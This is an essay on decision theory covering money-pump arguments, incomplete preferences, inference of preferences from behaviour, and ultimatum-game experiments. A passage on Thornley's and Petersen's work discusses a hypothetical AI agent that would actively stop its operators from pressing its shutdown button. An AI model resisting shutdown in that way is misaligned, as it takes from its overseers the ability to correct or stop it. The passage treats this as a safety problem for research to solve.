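Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They don't prefer either, and they still don't if a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an eleventh. Philosophers call this lack of preference without indifference a *preferential gap*, and preferences that contain one are *incomplete*.

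A is the egg, A− is the egg with 1 less in money, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either. It trades A for B and then B for A−, each time getting something it doesn't consider worse than what it gives up. It ends up with the original egg and 1 less in money.

No utility function fits these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A would have the same utility as B, and B the same as A−, so A and A− would have equal utility even though the agent prefers A. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes this point with pizza toppings.

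Still, the agent's preferences never force it into the loss, because it could refuse either trade without going against them. Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence that does force a cautious agent to pay. The dealer again makes his offers in turn and stops when the agent accepts one:

1. Pay 1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay 2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album, free of charge.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay 1.

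Refusing every offer would leave the agent with the egg for free. At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album for 1, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the free album it gets by accepting, so a cautious agent accepts. This means that at the second offer it is choosing between the egg for 2 and the free album, which it can't rank, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg for 2, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg for 1, so it accepts the first offer and pays 1 for the egg.

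### Refusing anything worse than what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks both schemes. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will not then take the egg with 1 less. In Gustafsson's sequence, an agent that has refused to pay 1 for the egg will not later pay 2 for it, and one that has refused the free album will not pay 1 for it. The agent can safely refuse the first offer, and it ends with either the egg or the album and all its money.

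Thornley argues that the rule never makes such an agent act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Transitivity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Suppose the agent earlier turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This could force it to act against a preference only if it also prefers Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to both remaining options, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

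The proof fails for a cyclic agent, as the dealer's three free or nearly free offers show. Once the agent has turned down B, the rule forbids it to take C, which it considers worse than B, so it keeps A even though it prefers C to A. The rule saves the agent money but makes it act against a preference, as Gauthier's version of resolute choice does.

For an agent with gaps in its preferences, the rule changes how the agent chooses without changing what it prefers. The usual complaint about resolute choice, that it makes an agent act against its preferences, doesn't apply. If the agent has no preference between the album and the egg with 1 less, keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, whatever its reason for keeping it.

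Gustafsson had considered a similar rule, the modest form of resolute choice, and objected that there would be nothing wrong with breaking it. Once the egg has gone, it is a sunk cost. He assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options an agent can still reach. On that assumption, the agent may take either the album or the cheaper version of the egg, and its history gives it no reason to favour the album.

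Even if that is right, an agent may still follow the rule, just as someone who can't decide between two restaurants may follow a rule of going to the nearer one. Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that such an agent is already irrational when it gives up the egg. He argues that if the agent traded the egg for the album and then the album for the cheaper egg, it would have made a mistake somewhere. The second trade would violate no preference over what was still available, so the mistake must be the first trade. Whether the first trade is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is irrational even if the agent keeps the album.

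He applies this even to an agent that is certain it will keep the album, and admits that the result may seem puzzling. It is hard to see what that agent has done wrong, since it swapped one thing for another that it considered no worse and knew it would stop there. The argument assumes that the earlier refusal can't count against the second trade, which someone who follows the rule disputes.

### The coherence debate

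Some writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to predict how capable machines will behave. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* observes that an agent with cyclic preferences about which city to be in will waste time on taxi rides, and describes this as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems". On this view, a machine that can avoid such waste will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

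Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. It is not about exploitation. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern choosing a worse option than one could have had, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

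That leaves money-pump arguments, which need premises that people can reject. One such premise is that the agent won't follow a rule like Thornley's. Rejecting it would also weaken Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, because they assume completeness. For the continuity axiom, he finds only what he describes as almost a money-pump argument.

This removes one reason to expect machines to have no gaps in their preferences, without giving any reason to expect gaps. Even a machine that a money pump could exploit in principle might never meet a dealer with the right goods and enough knowledge of its preferences, and finding every inconsistency in those preferences might use more of its resources than the occasional loss would.

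### Has the rule filled the gaps?

Anyone who designs an agent with gaps in its preferences will want to know whether the rule in effect removes them. Thornley has proposed using gaps to build an AI system that doesn't try to influence whether people shut it down, because it has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a more general rule for such agents, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still reach, then follows any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that, by its own preferences, the agent never ends up with less than it could have had, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

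In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. If the plan it happened to pick involved keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent would actively stop its operators from pressing it, even though it could have picked a different plan.

Petersen agreed that gaps alone don't make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal has further requirements for that purpose. But he denied that the agent's preferences had become complete. Suppose the agent is offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album, and takes the album. That doesn't show that it prefers the album to the egg plus a dollar, because it might take the egg plus a dollar if offered the same choice again. Petersen compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank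 hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

Wentworth and Petersen were partly asking different questions. Wentworth wanted to know what the agent will do after it has chosen, which may be all that matters to an operator standing next to the button. Petersen was describing which options the agent was willing to choose between beforehand.

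Petersen concedes that surprises can narrow the agent's choices. Suppose the agent turns down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album, expecting no further offers, and is then offered the plain egg for the album. It can't rank the egg and the album, but it must refuse, because it has already turned down something better than the plain egg. Petersen proves that this narrowing has a limit. If the options fall into several groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups, then at least one option from each group always remains open to an arbitrary choice.

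Someone who only saw the agent refuse the plain egg would probably conclude that it preferred the album. But an identical agent that had never turned down the egg plus a dollar might have accepted the swap.

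## Whether choices alone can show what changed

Someone watching an agent refuse threats can also mistake a rule it follows for a preference, and might have no way to discover the error. In 2010, contributors to the forum LessWrong argued about a closely related case, *Parfit's hitchhiker*.

### The hitchhiker who pays

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will rescue him only if the traveller will pay once he is safe. By then, paying gains him nothing, so a selfish traveller who chooses act by act would keep his money. The driver foresees this and leaves him there. The blackmail target faces the same kind of problem.

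Silas Barta (2010), in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, set the price at one cent and made the driver a perfect predictor who never speaks to the traveller. He then gave two explanations for why a survivor would pay. The survivor's utility function might give the driver's benefit enough weight that he would rather the driver had the cent. Or he might care only about himself but have an unusual decision theory, of the kind that gets travellers rescued. Barta called the two explanations "observationally equivalent" and preferred the second.

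A commenter called Perplexed thought that the traveller was using ordinary decision theory with an unusual utility function. In Perplexed's version, the traveller promises to pay, and the driver judges from his body language that he probably means it. The traveller later pays because he would dislike breaking his promise more than losing the money. On this account, natural selection gave people a standard decision theory and then adjusted what they want.

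Barta's traveller corresponds to the person who refuses to be exploited because of how they choose, and Perplexed's to the person who refuses because of what they prefer. Perplexed suggested comparing what the driver gets when the traveller has made a promise and when they haven't. That could distinguish a traveller who likes the driver from one who hates breaking promises. But Barta's selfish traveller might also pay only after making a promise, if the driver's prediction depended on one.

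### Counting assumptions

Barta argued that the selfish explanation requires fewer assumptions, because the other one adds a concern for the driver that nobody had reason to suspect. The selfish explanation does restrict which decision theories the survivor can have, but Barta didn't count this against it, since both explanations require the survivor to be someone the driver would rescue.

That last step seems wrong. Both explanations need a survivor who is disposed to pay, but that disposition could come from an unusual desire just as well as from an unusual decision theory. Attributing it to the decision theory also adds an assumption. Barta's own example of parents shows the difficulty. He compares natural selection to the driver, because it favours the genes of parents who look after their children, and suggests that parents might care only about themselves but have a decision theory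 that survives selection. Yet he also writes that selection weeded out parents without enough "built-in desire" to care for their children, which is a difference in what they want.

His better argument is that one decision theory might explain why people pay drivers, raise children and refuse to betray an accomplice, whereas Perplexed needs a separate value for each. On Perplexed's account, the traveller in the silent version of the hitchhiker story would even have to value keeping a promise he never made, though Perplexed dismissed that version as unrealistic.

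Another commenter had proposed that the payer accepts a constraint, like the "side constraints" of the philosopher Robert Nozick. Perplexed objected that a theory with both utilities and constraints has two kinds of thing where one would do. Perplexed also argued that hardly anyone keeps a promise whatever the stakes, so the dislike of breaking one must be finite.

Giving in when the threatened harm is large fits either explanation. Suppose a threatener that predicts targets' choices with 95% accuracy demands 10. A target that chooses by policy refuses as long as the threatened harm is less than 190. So does a target that chooses act by act and dislikes giving in as much as losing 180.

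### Describing outcomes finely enough

If the threatener demands 20 instead, the policy chooser refuses as long as the harm is less than 380, but the proud target gives in at 200. This seems to separate them. Someone who favours the pride explanation can reply, however, that the target dislikes giving in more when the demand is larger. Let the utility of paying a demand of D to a threatener with accuracy p be

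u(paying D at accuracy p) = −D · p/(1 − p)

If the demand is 10 and the threatened harm is 100, the target refuses at an accuracy of 0.95, where paying is worth −190, but pays at 0.8, where it is worth −40. If the threatener predicts no better than a coin toss, paying is worth −D, the same as any other loss of that size. An agent with these utilities that always takes the best available act refuses exactly the threats that the policy chooser refuses. This goes further than MacIntosh's exemption for threateners whom nothing could have deterred, because the dislike now varies with everything that matters to the choice of policy.

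Almost any policy maximises some utility function if outcomes are described finely enough. "Paying", for example, can be split into paying under threat and paying without one, and split again by the amount paid and the threatener's accuracy. Everitt and colleagues' construction is the extreme case, because it gives the top score to whatever the policy prescribes. Even the stamp collector's preferences need not count as cyclic if "A, when I could have had C" is a different outcome from "A, when I could have had B". But if outcomes can be split this finely, saying that an agent maximises utility rules out hardly anything it might do.

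John Broome proposed that a theorist may treat two outcomes as distinct only if some difference between them could justify a preference (described in Buchak's 2009 review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*). The colour of the threatener's hat presumably couldn't, so Broome's rule excludes a utility function on which paying is worse when the hat is green. It is harder to say whether a loss is worse because it came from a threat, and MacIntosh and Gustafsson would probably disagree about that. The formula above looks more suspect than ordinary pride, because it is hard to see why anyone should mind paying a perceptive threatener more than paying a clumsy one, except that refusing perceptive threateners is the better policy.

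Buchak reports that Bermúdez finds Broome's rule circular, because applying it requires knowing which preferences are rational, and that is part of what decision theory was supposed to determine.

The rule also fits this problem badly, because agents can have preferences they shouldn't have. Buchak gives an example from the philosopher Frederic Schick, in which a surgeon operating on a murderer assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", although these are the same event. Anyone trying to predict what the surgeon will do needs both descriptions, whether or not the surgeon is right to distinguish them. Similarly, Broome's rule might show that pride is irrational, but a particular refuser could still be proud.

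### Planners and rewards

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this is impossible without assumptions about how the agent chooses. They divide an agent into a *reward function* R, which scores each act in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. R plays the role of a utility function, and p plays the role of a decision procedure. A planner and a reward function fit an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

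Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. Every reward function is still possible, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns that policy.

Here are three ways to split up a target that refuses in the blackmail case, where the threatener's accuracy is 0.95.

| How the target chooses | Value of paying | Value of suffering the harm |
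|---|---|---|
| Takes the best act available now | −150 | −100 |
| Follows the best policy | −10 | −100 |
| Refuses, whatever it values | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the refuser by preference, the middle row shows the refuser by method, and the bottom row shows a target that wants nothing and refuses by reflex. The target would also refuse if we reversed the top row, so that it valued paying at +150 and the harm at +100 but always took the available act it valued least.

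The obvious way to exclude such absurd splits is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Given any pair that fits, a little extra code can apply the planner to the reward function to produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.

But the absurd pairs need hardly any more code than the policy. One pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the act with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also adds very little code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

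Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record people's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. A critic could reply that the sensible pair, however complex, might still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Physics also allows absurd splits, such as putting the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and having laws that do nothing, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

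In the blackmail case, the serious candidates are pride and policy choice, and each takes only a few lines to describe. Program length depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the order of two descriptions that are nearly the same length. Barta's remark to Perplexed that "you're entitled to your own aesthetics, but not your own complexity" is therefore too confident when the difference is this small. Length is also an unreliable way to separate policy choice from the finely adjusted dislike, because the formula for that dislike contains the same calculation of the best policy, moved from the decision procedure into the utility function.

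People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which cannot come from observation alone. Someone who assumes that people take the best act available will explain a refusal by pride, while someone who assumes that a loss of 10 is just a loss of 10 will look for a policy.

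### What more observation can settle

Researchers can learn more about rewards if they assume that they know the planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning that assume agents maximise expected reward. Many reward functions still fit the same behaviour. One can assign any bonus h(s) to each situation s and replace the reward r(s, a) for act a with

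r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows, E is the expected value, and β is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to this one. Over time, the bonuses cancel out except for the one attached to the starting situation, so the agent behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same environment doesn't remove this ambiguity. Observing the agent in a second environment can. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments determine the rewards up to a constant, if acts have sufficiently different effects in each.

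This ambiguity doesn't matter much for the refuser, because the bonuses never change which act is best. A single refusal shows that the target ranks refusing above paying if the observer may assume that it takes the best act available, but that assumption is what is in dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that uncertainty about the planner may remain no matter how many environments the observer tries.

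Assuming the wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model of how people choose will be entirely accurate, and work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards go wrong. In the blackmail case, an observer who mistakes a policy chooser for an act-by-act chooser will infer a dislike of at least 90 that the chooser doesn't have.

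A good fit to past behaviour wouldn't reveal the error. Rawat and Rust note that one can always set the reward for an act equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. A target that refuses 99 times in 100 then gets about −0.01 for refusing and −4.6 for paying. These rewards reproduce its behaviour perfectly, but they may predict the wrong act if its circumstances change.

Another approach is to learn the planner along with the rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which excludes a planner that has memorised one policy. But a person who maximises a reward behaves just like one who minimises the negative of that reward, so the method needs a further assumption to exclude the minimiser. Even with that assumption, either pride or policy choice could still explain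 why someone refuses to be exploited.

The agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its model of the world. A target with no pride and an ordinary decision procedure will refuse if it thinks the threatener is less than 10% likely to do the harm. In the blackmail case that belief would be wrong, since the threatener has bound itself, but the refusal would look the same as one caused by pride or a different decision procedure.

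A threatener may not need to know whether a target's preferences changed or its way of choosing did. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an agent that changes another agent's circumstances and watches the response, to learn only what matters strategically about the other agent's rewards. Similarly, a blackmailer choosing a target wants to know who will pay, and rival explanations of a target's behavior can lead to the same prediction.

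### What a preference is

Philosophers and economists who regard preferences as only a summary of choices would say that if two explanations fit everything an agent would ever do, there is no fact about which is right. To them, saying that the target prefers refusing just means that it refuses when it could pay. The policy chooser and the target with the finely adjusted dislike are then the same agent under two descriptions, and it makes no sense to ask whether its preferences or its method changed. MacIntosh's complaint that an agent who refuses because of its method acts against its preferences also fails, because on this view nobody can act against their preferences. Perplexed came close to this view by defending ordinary decision theory as a more useful model, without claiming that it was closer to reality. Barta, in arguing from simplicity about which explanation is more probable, assumed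 that one of them is true.

Buchak explains why Bermúdez is dissatisfied with the view that preferences only summarise choices. On this view, preferences can't explain choices. Saying that an agent refused because it preferred to would just repeat that it refused. The view also gives little guidance about choices the agent has never faced.

A modified version recognises a preference only where an agent's choices and words agree. Under this version, a target that refuses to pay but says it would rather pay has no settled preference until it decides whether to endorse its choice or its words. Bermúdez argues that it would need another settled preference to make that decision, and so on without end.

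Others take preferences to be inner states that cause choices. On this view, there is a fact about what changed even if no behaviour could reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call looks the same either way, but she reached it by different steps. An investigator who could examine those steps and tell what each one represented might learn what she wants. In a blackmail target, the investigator might find a stored penalty for giving in, or a calculation of how threateners respond to each policy.

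The investigator might also find neither changed preferences nor a changed way of choosing. A commenter on Barta's post argued that people don't maximise anything, and mostly act to keep their feelings and perceptions within limits they can tolerate. Someone might refuse a blackmailer because submitting feels intolerable. That feeling is like a preference because it is about what happens, but it is also like a rule because it excludes an option instead of being weighed against the threatened harm. If people work like this, they may not have a separate utility function and decision procedure, and asking which one changed would assume a separation that doesn't exist.

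On a third view, an agent's preferences are whatever best makes sense of the agent as a whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this view and called this way of understanding an agent the "intentional stance". An interpreter looks for beliefs, desires and a way of choosing that together fit what the agent does and says. As Buchak notes, interpreters avoid attributing desires that an act plainly frustrates. When the only evidence is a single refusal, this favours explaining it by pride. But the target makes more sense as a policy chooser if it began refusing after working out what deterrence was worth to it and, after suffering the harm, says that paying would have been far better.

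On this view, the question often has an answer, but if two interpretations make equally good sense of everything about the target, there is no further fact to discover. Interpreters also need normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even in one person from one occasion to another. Two careful interpreters could therefore disagree about the same refuser even if neither has missed any evidence.

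## Tests that separate the two, and what experiments on people found

Behaviour alone can't rule out every unusual preference, but an observer comparing only two candidates can look for situations in which they would act differently. Suppose one target chooses act by act and has a fixed dislike of giving in, with k = 91. This is barely enough to make it refuse in the blackmail case, where it values paying at −101 and suffering the harm at −100. The other target has no such dislike and follows the best policy. Both know the accuracy of the threatener's predictions about them, which is 0.95 unless the table gives another figure.

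| Situation | Refuser by preference (k = 91) | Refuser by method |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary blackmail case | Refuses | Refuses |
| The threatener would have made the threat whatever the target's policy | Refuses, loses 100 | Pays, loses 10 |
| The threatener's accuracy is only 0.8 | Refuses | Pays |
| The threatened harm is 150 | Pays | Refuses |
| The threat has lapsed, but a payment of 10 is about to go out by mistake | Spends up to 101 to cancel it | Spends up to 10 to cancel it |
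| Someone offers to delete the disposition to refuse after a threat has arrived | Declines | Declines |

The test with an indiscriminate threatener separates the two most sharply, and the observer doesn't have to convince the policy chooser that this particular threatener is indiscriminate. If the target can't tell which threateners are indiscriminate, paying becomes the better policy once it thinks that more than one potential threatener in 21 is. Refusing an indiscriminate threatener leaves the target 90 worse off than paying would, while refusing the others leaves it only 4.5 better off on average.

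At an accuracy of 0.8, the policy chooser pays, because refusing is the better policy only when accuracy is above 10/11. The target with a fixed dislike ignores accuracy, so it refuses. Raising the harm to 150 while keeping accuracy at 0.95 reverses the pattern. The policy chooser refuses, because at that accuracy it gives in only once the harm reaches 190. The other target pays, because it prefers a loss of 101 to a loss of 150, though a stronger dislike would make it refuse too.

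The mistaken payment tests for the dislike when there is nothing left to deter. Suppose the target has refused, the threatener has given up, and the target's bank is about to send the 10 anyway. The policy chooser counts this as a loss of only 10, provided that no threatener could have foreseen or arranged the error, while a target that hates a threatener getting its money counts it as a loss of 101. A high bid to cancel the payment is therefore good evidence of a changed preference. A low bid is weaker evidence against one, because some proud people mind only *deciding* to give in and wouldn't much care about a bank's mistake.

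Offering to delete an agent's disposition to refuse threats doesn't show whether its preferences or its way of choosing has changed, because either kind of agent would decline. An agent that dislikes giving in judges the offer by its present values, as MacIntosh explained, and so turns it down. An agent that chooses by policy declines because accepting such offers amounts to a policy of giving in, which a threatener would predict. The offer would identify only an agent that had resolved to refuse and now thought the resolution had served its purpose, since that agent would accept.

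A designer could make a preference pass all these tests by attaching enough conditions to it, but those conditions would cover only the situations the designer foresaw. If a target also responds correctly to a situation that nobody foresaw when it acquired its preferences, it is probably working out the best policy, either in its decision procedure or in its utility function.

### The ultimatum game

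Economists and psychologists have run something close to these tests on people, using the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money and chooses act by act will accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this will offer very little. As in the blackmail case, the responder benefits from being known as someone who refuses. The proposer isn't making a threat, though, since the responder is the one who can do harm at a cost to herself.

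People don't play the ultimatum game as selfish act-by-act choosers would. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, report that an even split is the most common offer in many experiments, and that around half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent. According to *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers*, researchers have found such rejections in many countries and with large sums of money at stake.

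One explanation is that people really dislike unfairness. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that expresses *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal results. For a responder who gets x while the proposer gets a larger amount y, it is

u = x − α(y − x)

where α measures how much she minds being behind. (A further term, which doesn't matter here, covers being ahead.) If the proposer offers 2 out of 10, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects if α is greater than one third. She resembles the refuser by preference, because she takes the best act available but cares about something besides her own money.

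The other explanation is that people follow a habit suited to repeated dealings. Outside the laboratory, someone who accepts a bad deal may be offered worse ones later. *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers* describes the suggestion that people act as if accepting a low offer could damage their reputation, even when it can't. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* suggests that participants bring lessons from everyday life into anonymous games they play only once. Civai (2013), in *Rejecting unfairness*, treats rejection as the way people respond to inequality unless they have a particular reason not to.

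Someone with this habit may want nothing but money and still turn it down. She refuses because of how she chooses, but her method is cruder than that of the policy chooser in the table, who would notice that nobody could predict or remember her choice and would accept. The dislike and the habit both lead people to reject low offers in the ultimatum game, so telling them apart requires a different game.

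### Refusing when it costs only oneself

In the *impunity game*, a responder who rejects the offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps his share. In the *private* impunity game, he never learns that she rejected it. Like a target facing an indiscriminate threatener, she loses something by refusing, and her refusal doesn't change what the other side does.

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function implies that nobody will reject an offer in this game. If the responder turns down 2 out of 10, she gets 0 and the proposer still gets 8, which is worth −8α to her, where α measures how much she minds being behind. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α, which is better by 2 + 2α, so the more she minds being behind, the more reason she has to accept. A responder who wants to punish the proposer also has no reason to reject, because he keeps his 8 either way. But someone who rejects low offers from habit might do so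 in this game too.

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared the ultimatum game, the impunity game and the private version of the impunity game. They ran three studies, in which responders either stated in advance which offers they would accept, answered a single offer, or answered a series of offers from different people. In the ultimatum game, 60 to 70 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers, which gave them 200 yen out of 1,000. In the impunity game, 30 to 40 per cent did, and the rate was similar in the private version. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences, and that doing so earns them a reputation over time for reliably refusing.

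Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that these responders had felt somewhat observed. In two of the studies, an experimenter collected each person's sealed envelope and later returned it with any money in it, so participants may have thought the experimenter knew what they had chosen.

Ma and colleagues therefore gave 427 students at a Chinese university envelopes containing an offer and the money. Each student went into a cubicle, took the money or left it in the envelope, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. An experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched some of the students, while the others were alone. Some students learned from their envelopes that the proposer would find out their decision, and others that he wouldn't. The proposers were fictitious, but the students believed they were real. These are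 the rejection rates among the 355 students who were offered 2 yuan out of 10.

| | Proposer will learn of the decision | Proposer will never learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watches | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watches | 52.6% | 31.3% |

An audience, whether the proposer or the experimenter, raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points. This increase looks like ordinary concern for reputation, an instrumental preference like the shopkeeper's. Reputation can't explain the remaining 31.3 per cent if the students trusted the ballot box.

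Ma and colleagues attribute those rejections to negative emotions, but they reach this conclusion by excluding other motives, and a habit of refusing would produce the same figure. Some of the rejections may not have been reactions to unfair treatment. The students also filled in an unpaid questionnaire about every possible division. In the fully private condition, 35.9 per cent said they would reject 2 out of 10, 26.1 per cent said they would reject 9, and only 7.6 per cent said they would reject an even split. Those who would reject 9 may have disliked any unequal offer, even one in their favour, or some of them may have answered carelessly because no money depended on it.

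### Studies that found fewer refusals

Buskens and colleagues mention two other studies, from the 1990s, in which people hardly ever rejected offers in the impunity game. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the low rejection rate in one of them to its instructions, which didn't use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that proposers in this game can safely make low offers, so responders may come to expect them and stop objecting.

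To avoid this problem, Buskens and colleagues had real proposers make offers without knowing which game they were playing, while responders did know. Proposers saw only their total earnings at the end. They recruited 156 students in Utrecht and made half of them proposers, who could offer either an even split or 20 per cent. Each student played 24 rounds of each game with changing partners. Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

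Yet the responders later reported being angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game. If anger simply overrode their judgement, they should have rejected more offers there. Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the muscles used for frowning. Unfair offers slightly increased this activity, but it didn't predict who would reject offers in the ultimatum game. They concluded that people reject an unfair offer because of what rejection does to the proposer.

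The design may have helped produce this result. People who switch between the two games are likely to notice that rejecting achieves nothing in one of them, and 24 rounds give a habit time to fade. So the low rate is evidence against a habit that people can't break, but not against one they drop once they see it isn't working.

*Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game* (Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego, 2023) also found a low rejection rate in an online experiment in Spain, where 12.44 per cent of nearly 600 responders rejected an offer of 20 per cent. They were asked to imagine a partner, and everyone had the same chance of winning a 50-euro prize, whatever they chose. Rejecting the offer therefore cost them nothing, which should have made it easier, but an imaginary proposer may not have seemed very insulting.

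*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) used real partners and a much larger sample, 2,572 people in two online studies. The sum to divide was only ten cents or ten pence. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and in the impunity game the proposer never learned this minimum. In the first study, the average minimum was 3.96 out of 10 in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in the impunity game. Almost a third of responders in the impunity game demanded at least half of the money, although the only possible effect was to leave themselves with nothing.

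### What the refusals reveal

Every direct comparison described here found more refusals in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the same difference for offers of 15 yuan or less out of 50. Many people, then, refuse partly because refusing deprives the proposer of money. This fits a preference about outcomes better than a habit of rejecting low offers regardless of the rules.

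It is less clear whether people who reject unfair offers want equality or revenge. Horita and Yamagishi, in *Rejection of unintentionally unfair offers in an ultimatum game*, found that some of their 137 participants rejected unfair offers that nobody had made intentionally. These participants had no one to punish, so a dislike of inequality explains their choices better. Buskens and colleagues lean towards revenge because the angry expressions continued after a rejection had made both sides equal, though they call this evidence tentative. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people reject fewer offers when they think the proposer is a computer. This fits both motives, since a computer can't be punished and can't become richer than the player.

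If refusing came from a general concern for fairness, people who refuse should also treat others fairly. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence*, found no such connection, and suggested that responders rejected unfair offers to avoid being given an inferior status. But the question remains open, because in the Utrecht experiment responders who gave more weight to other people's earnings rejected 46 per cent of unfair offers, compared with 27 per cent for the rest.

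An offer can also insult the responder by what it assumes about her. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes the idea that a proposer would make a low offer only if he thought the responder was likely to accept it. She may resent being taken for someone who gives in, just as a proud blackmail target might resent the blackmailer's prediction that he would pay.

The refusals in the private impunity game are harder to explain by a preference about outcomes, since the responder gives up money and the proposer keeps his. In their second study, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara told some responders to decide according to what they thought was morally right. This made no significant difference in the ultimatum game, but in the impunity game it raised the smallest acceptable offer from 3.39 to 4.23. Thinking about morality made people more willing to refuse at their own expense, although it gave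 them no new way to affect the proposer.

In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's first study, people who cared most about preventing harm and ensuring fairness demanded less in the impunity game, perhaps because they saw that refusing would help no one, while those who cared most about loyalty, authority and purity demanded more. The researchers connect this with the difference between judging acts by their consequences and judging them by rules, though this part of their analysis was exploratory.

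A rule of this kind need not be a changed method, because economists can also write it into a utility function. Doñate-Buendía and colleagues use one of the form

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a)

where π(a) is the money that act a brings, v is the value of that money to the agent, P(a) is how right the agent thinks the act is, and μ is how much she cares about doing what she thinks right. A responder with a large enough μ refuses even in private because refusing is what she most wants to do. Someone following a habit refuses too, without valuing the refusal.

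The mistaken payment in the table suggests a further experiment. Experimenters could tell some responders that the computer had recorded an acceptance by mistake, and let them pay to cancel it. Someone who hates having an insulting share of the money might give up more than the share was worth. Someone who only had a habit of rejecting offers would have no reason to do that. But someone who objected only to choosing to accept might let the mistake stand, as with the bank's error.

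### Emotions as commitments

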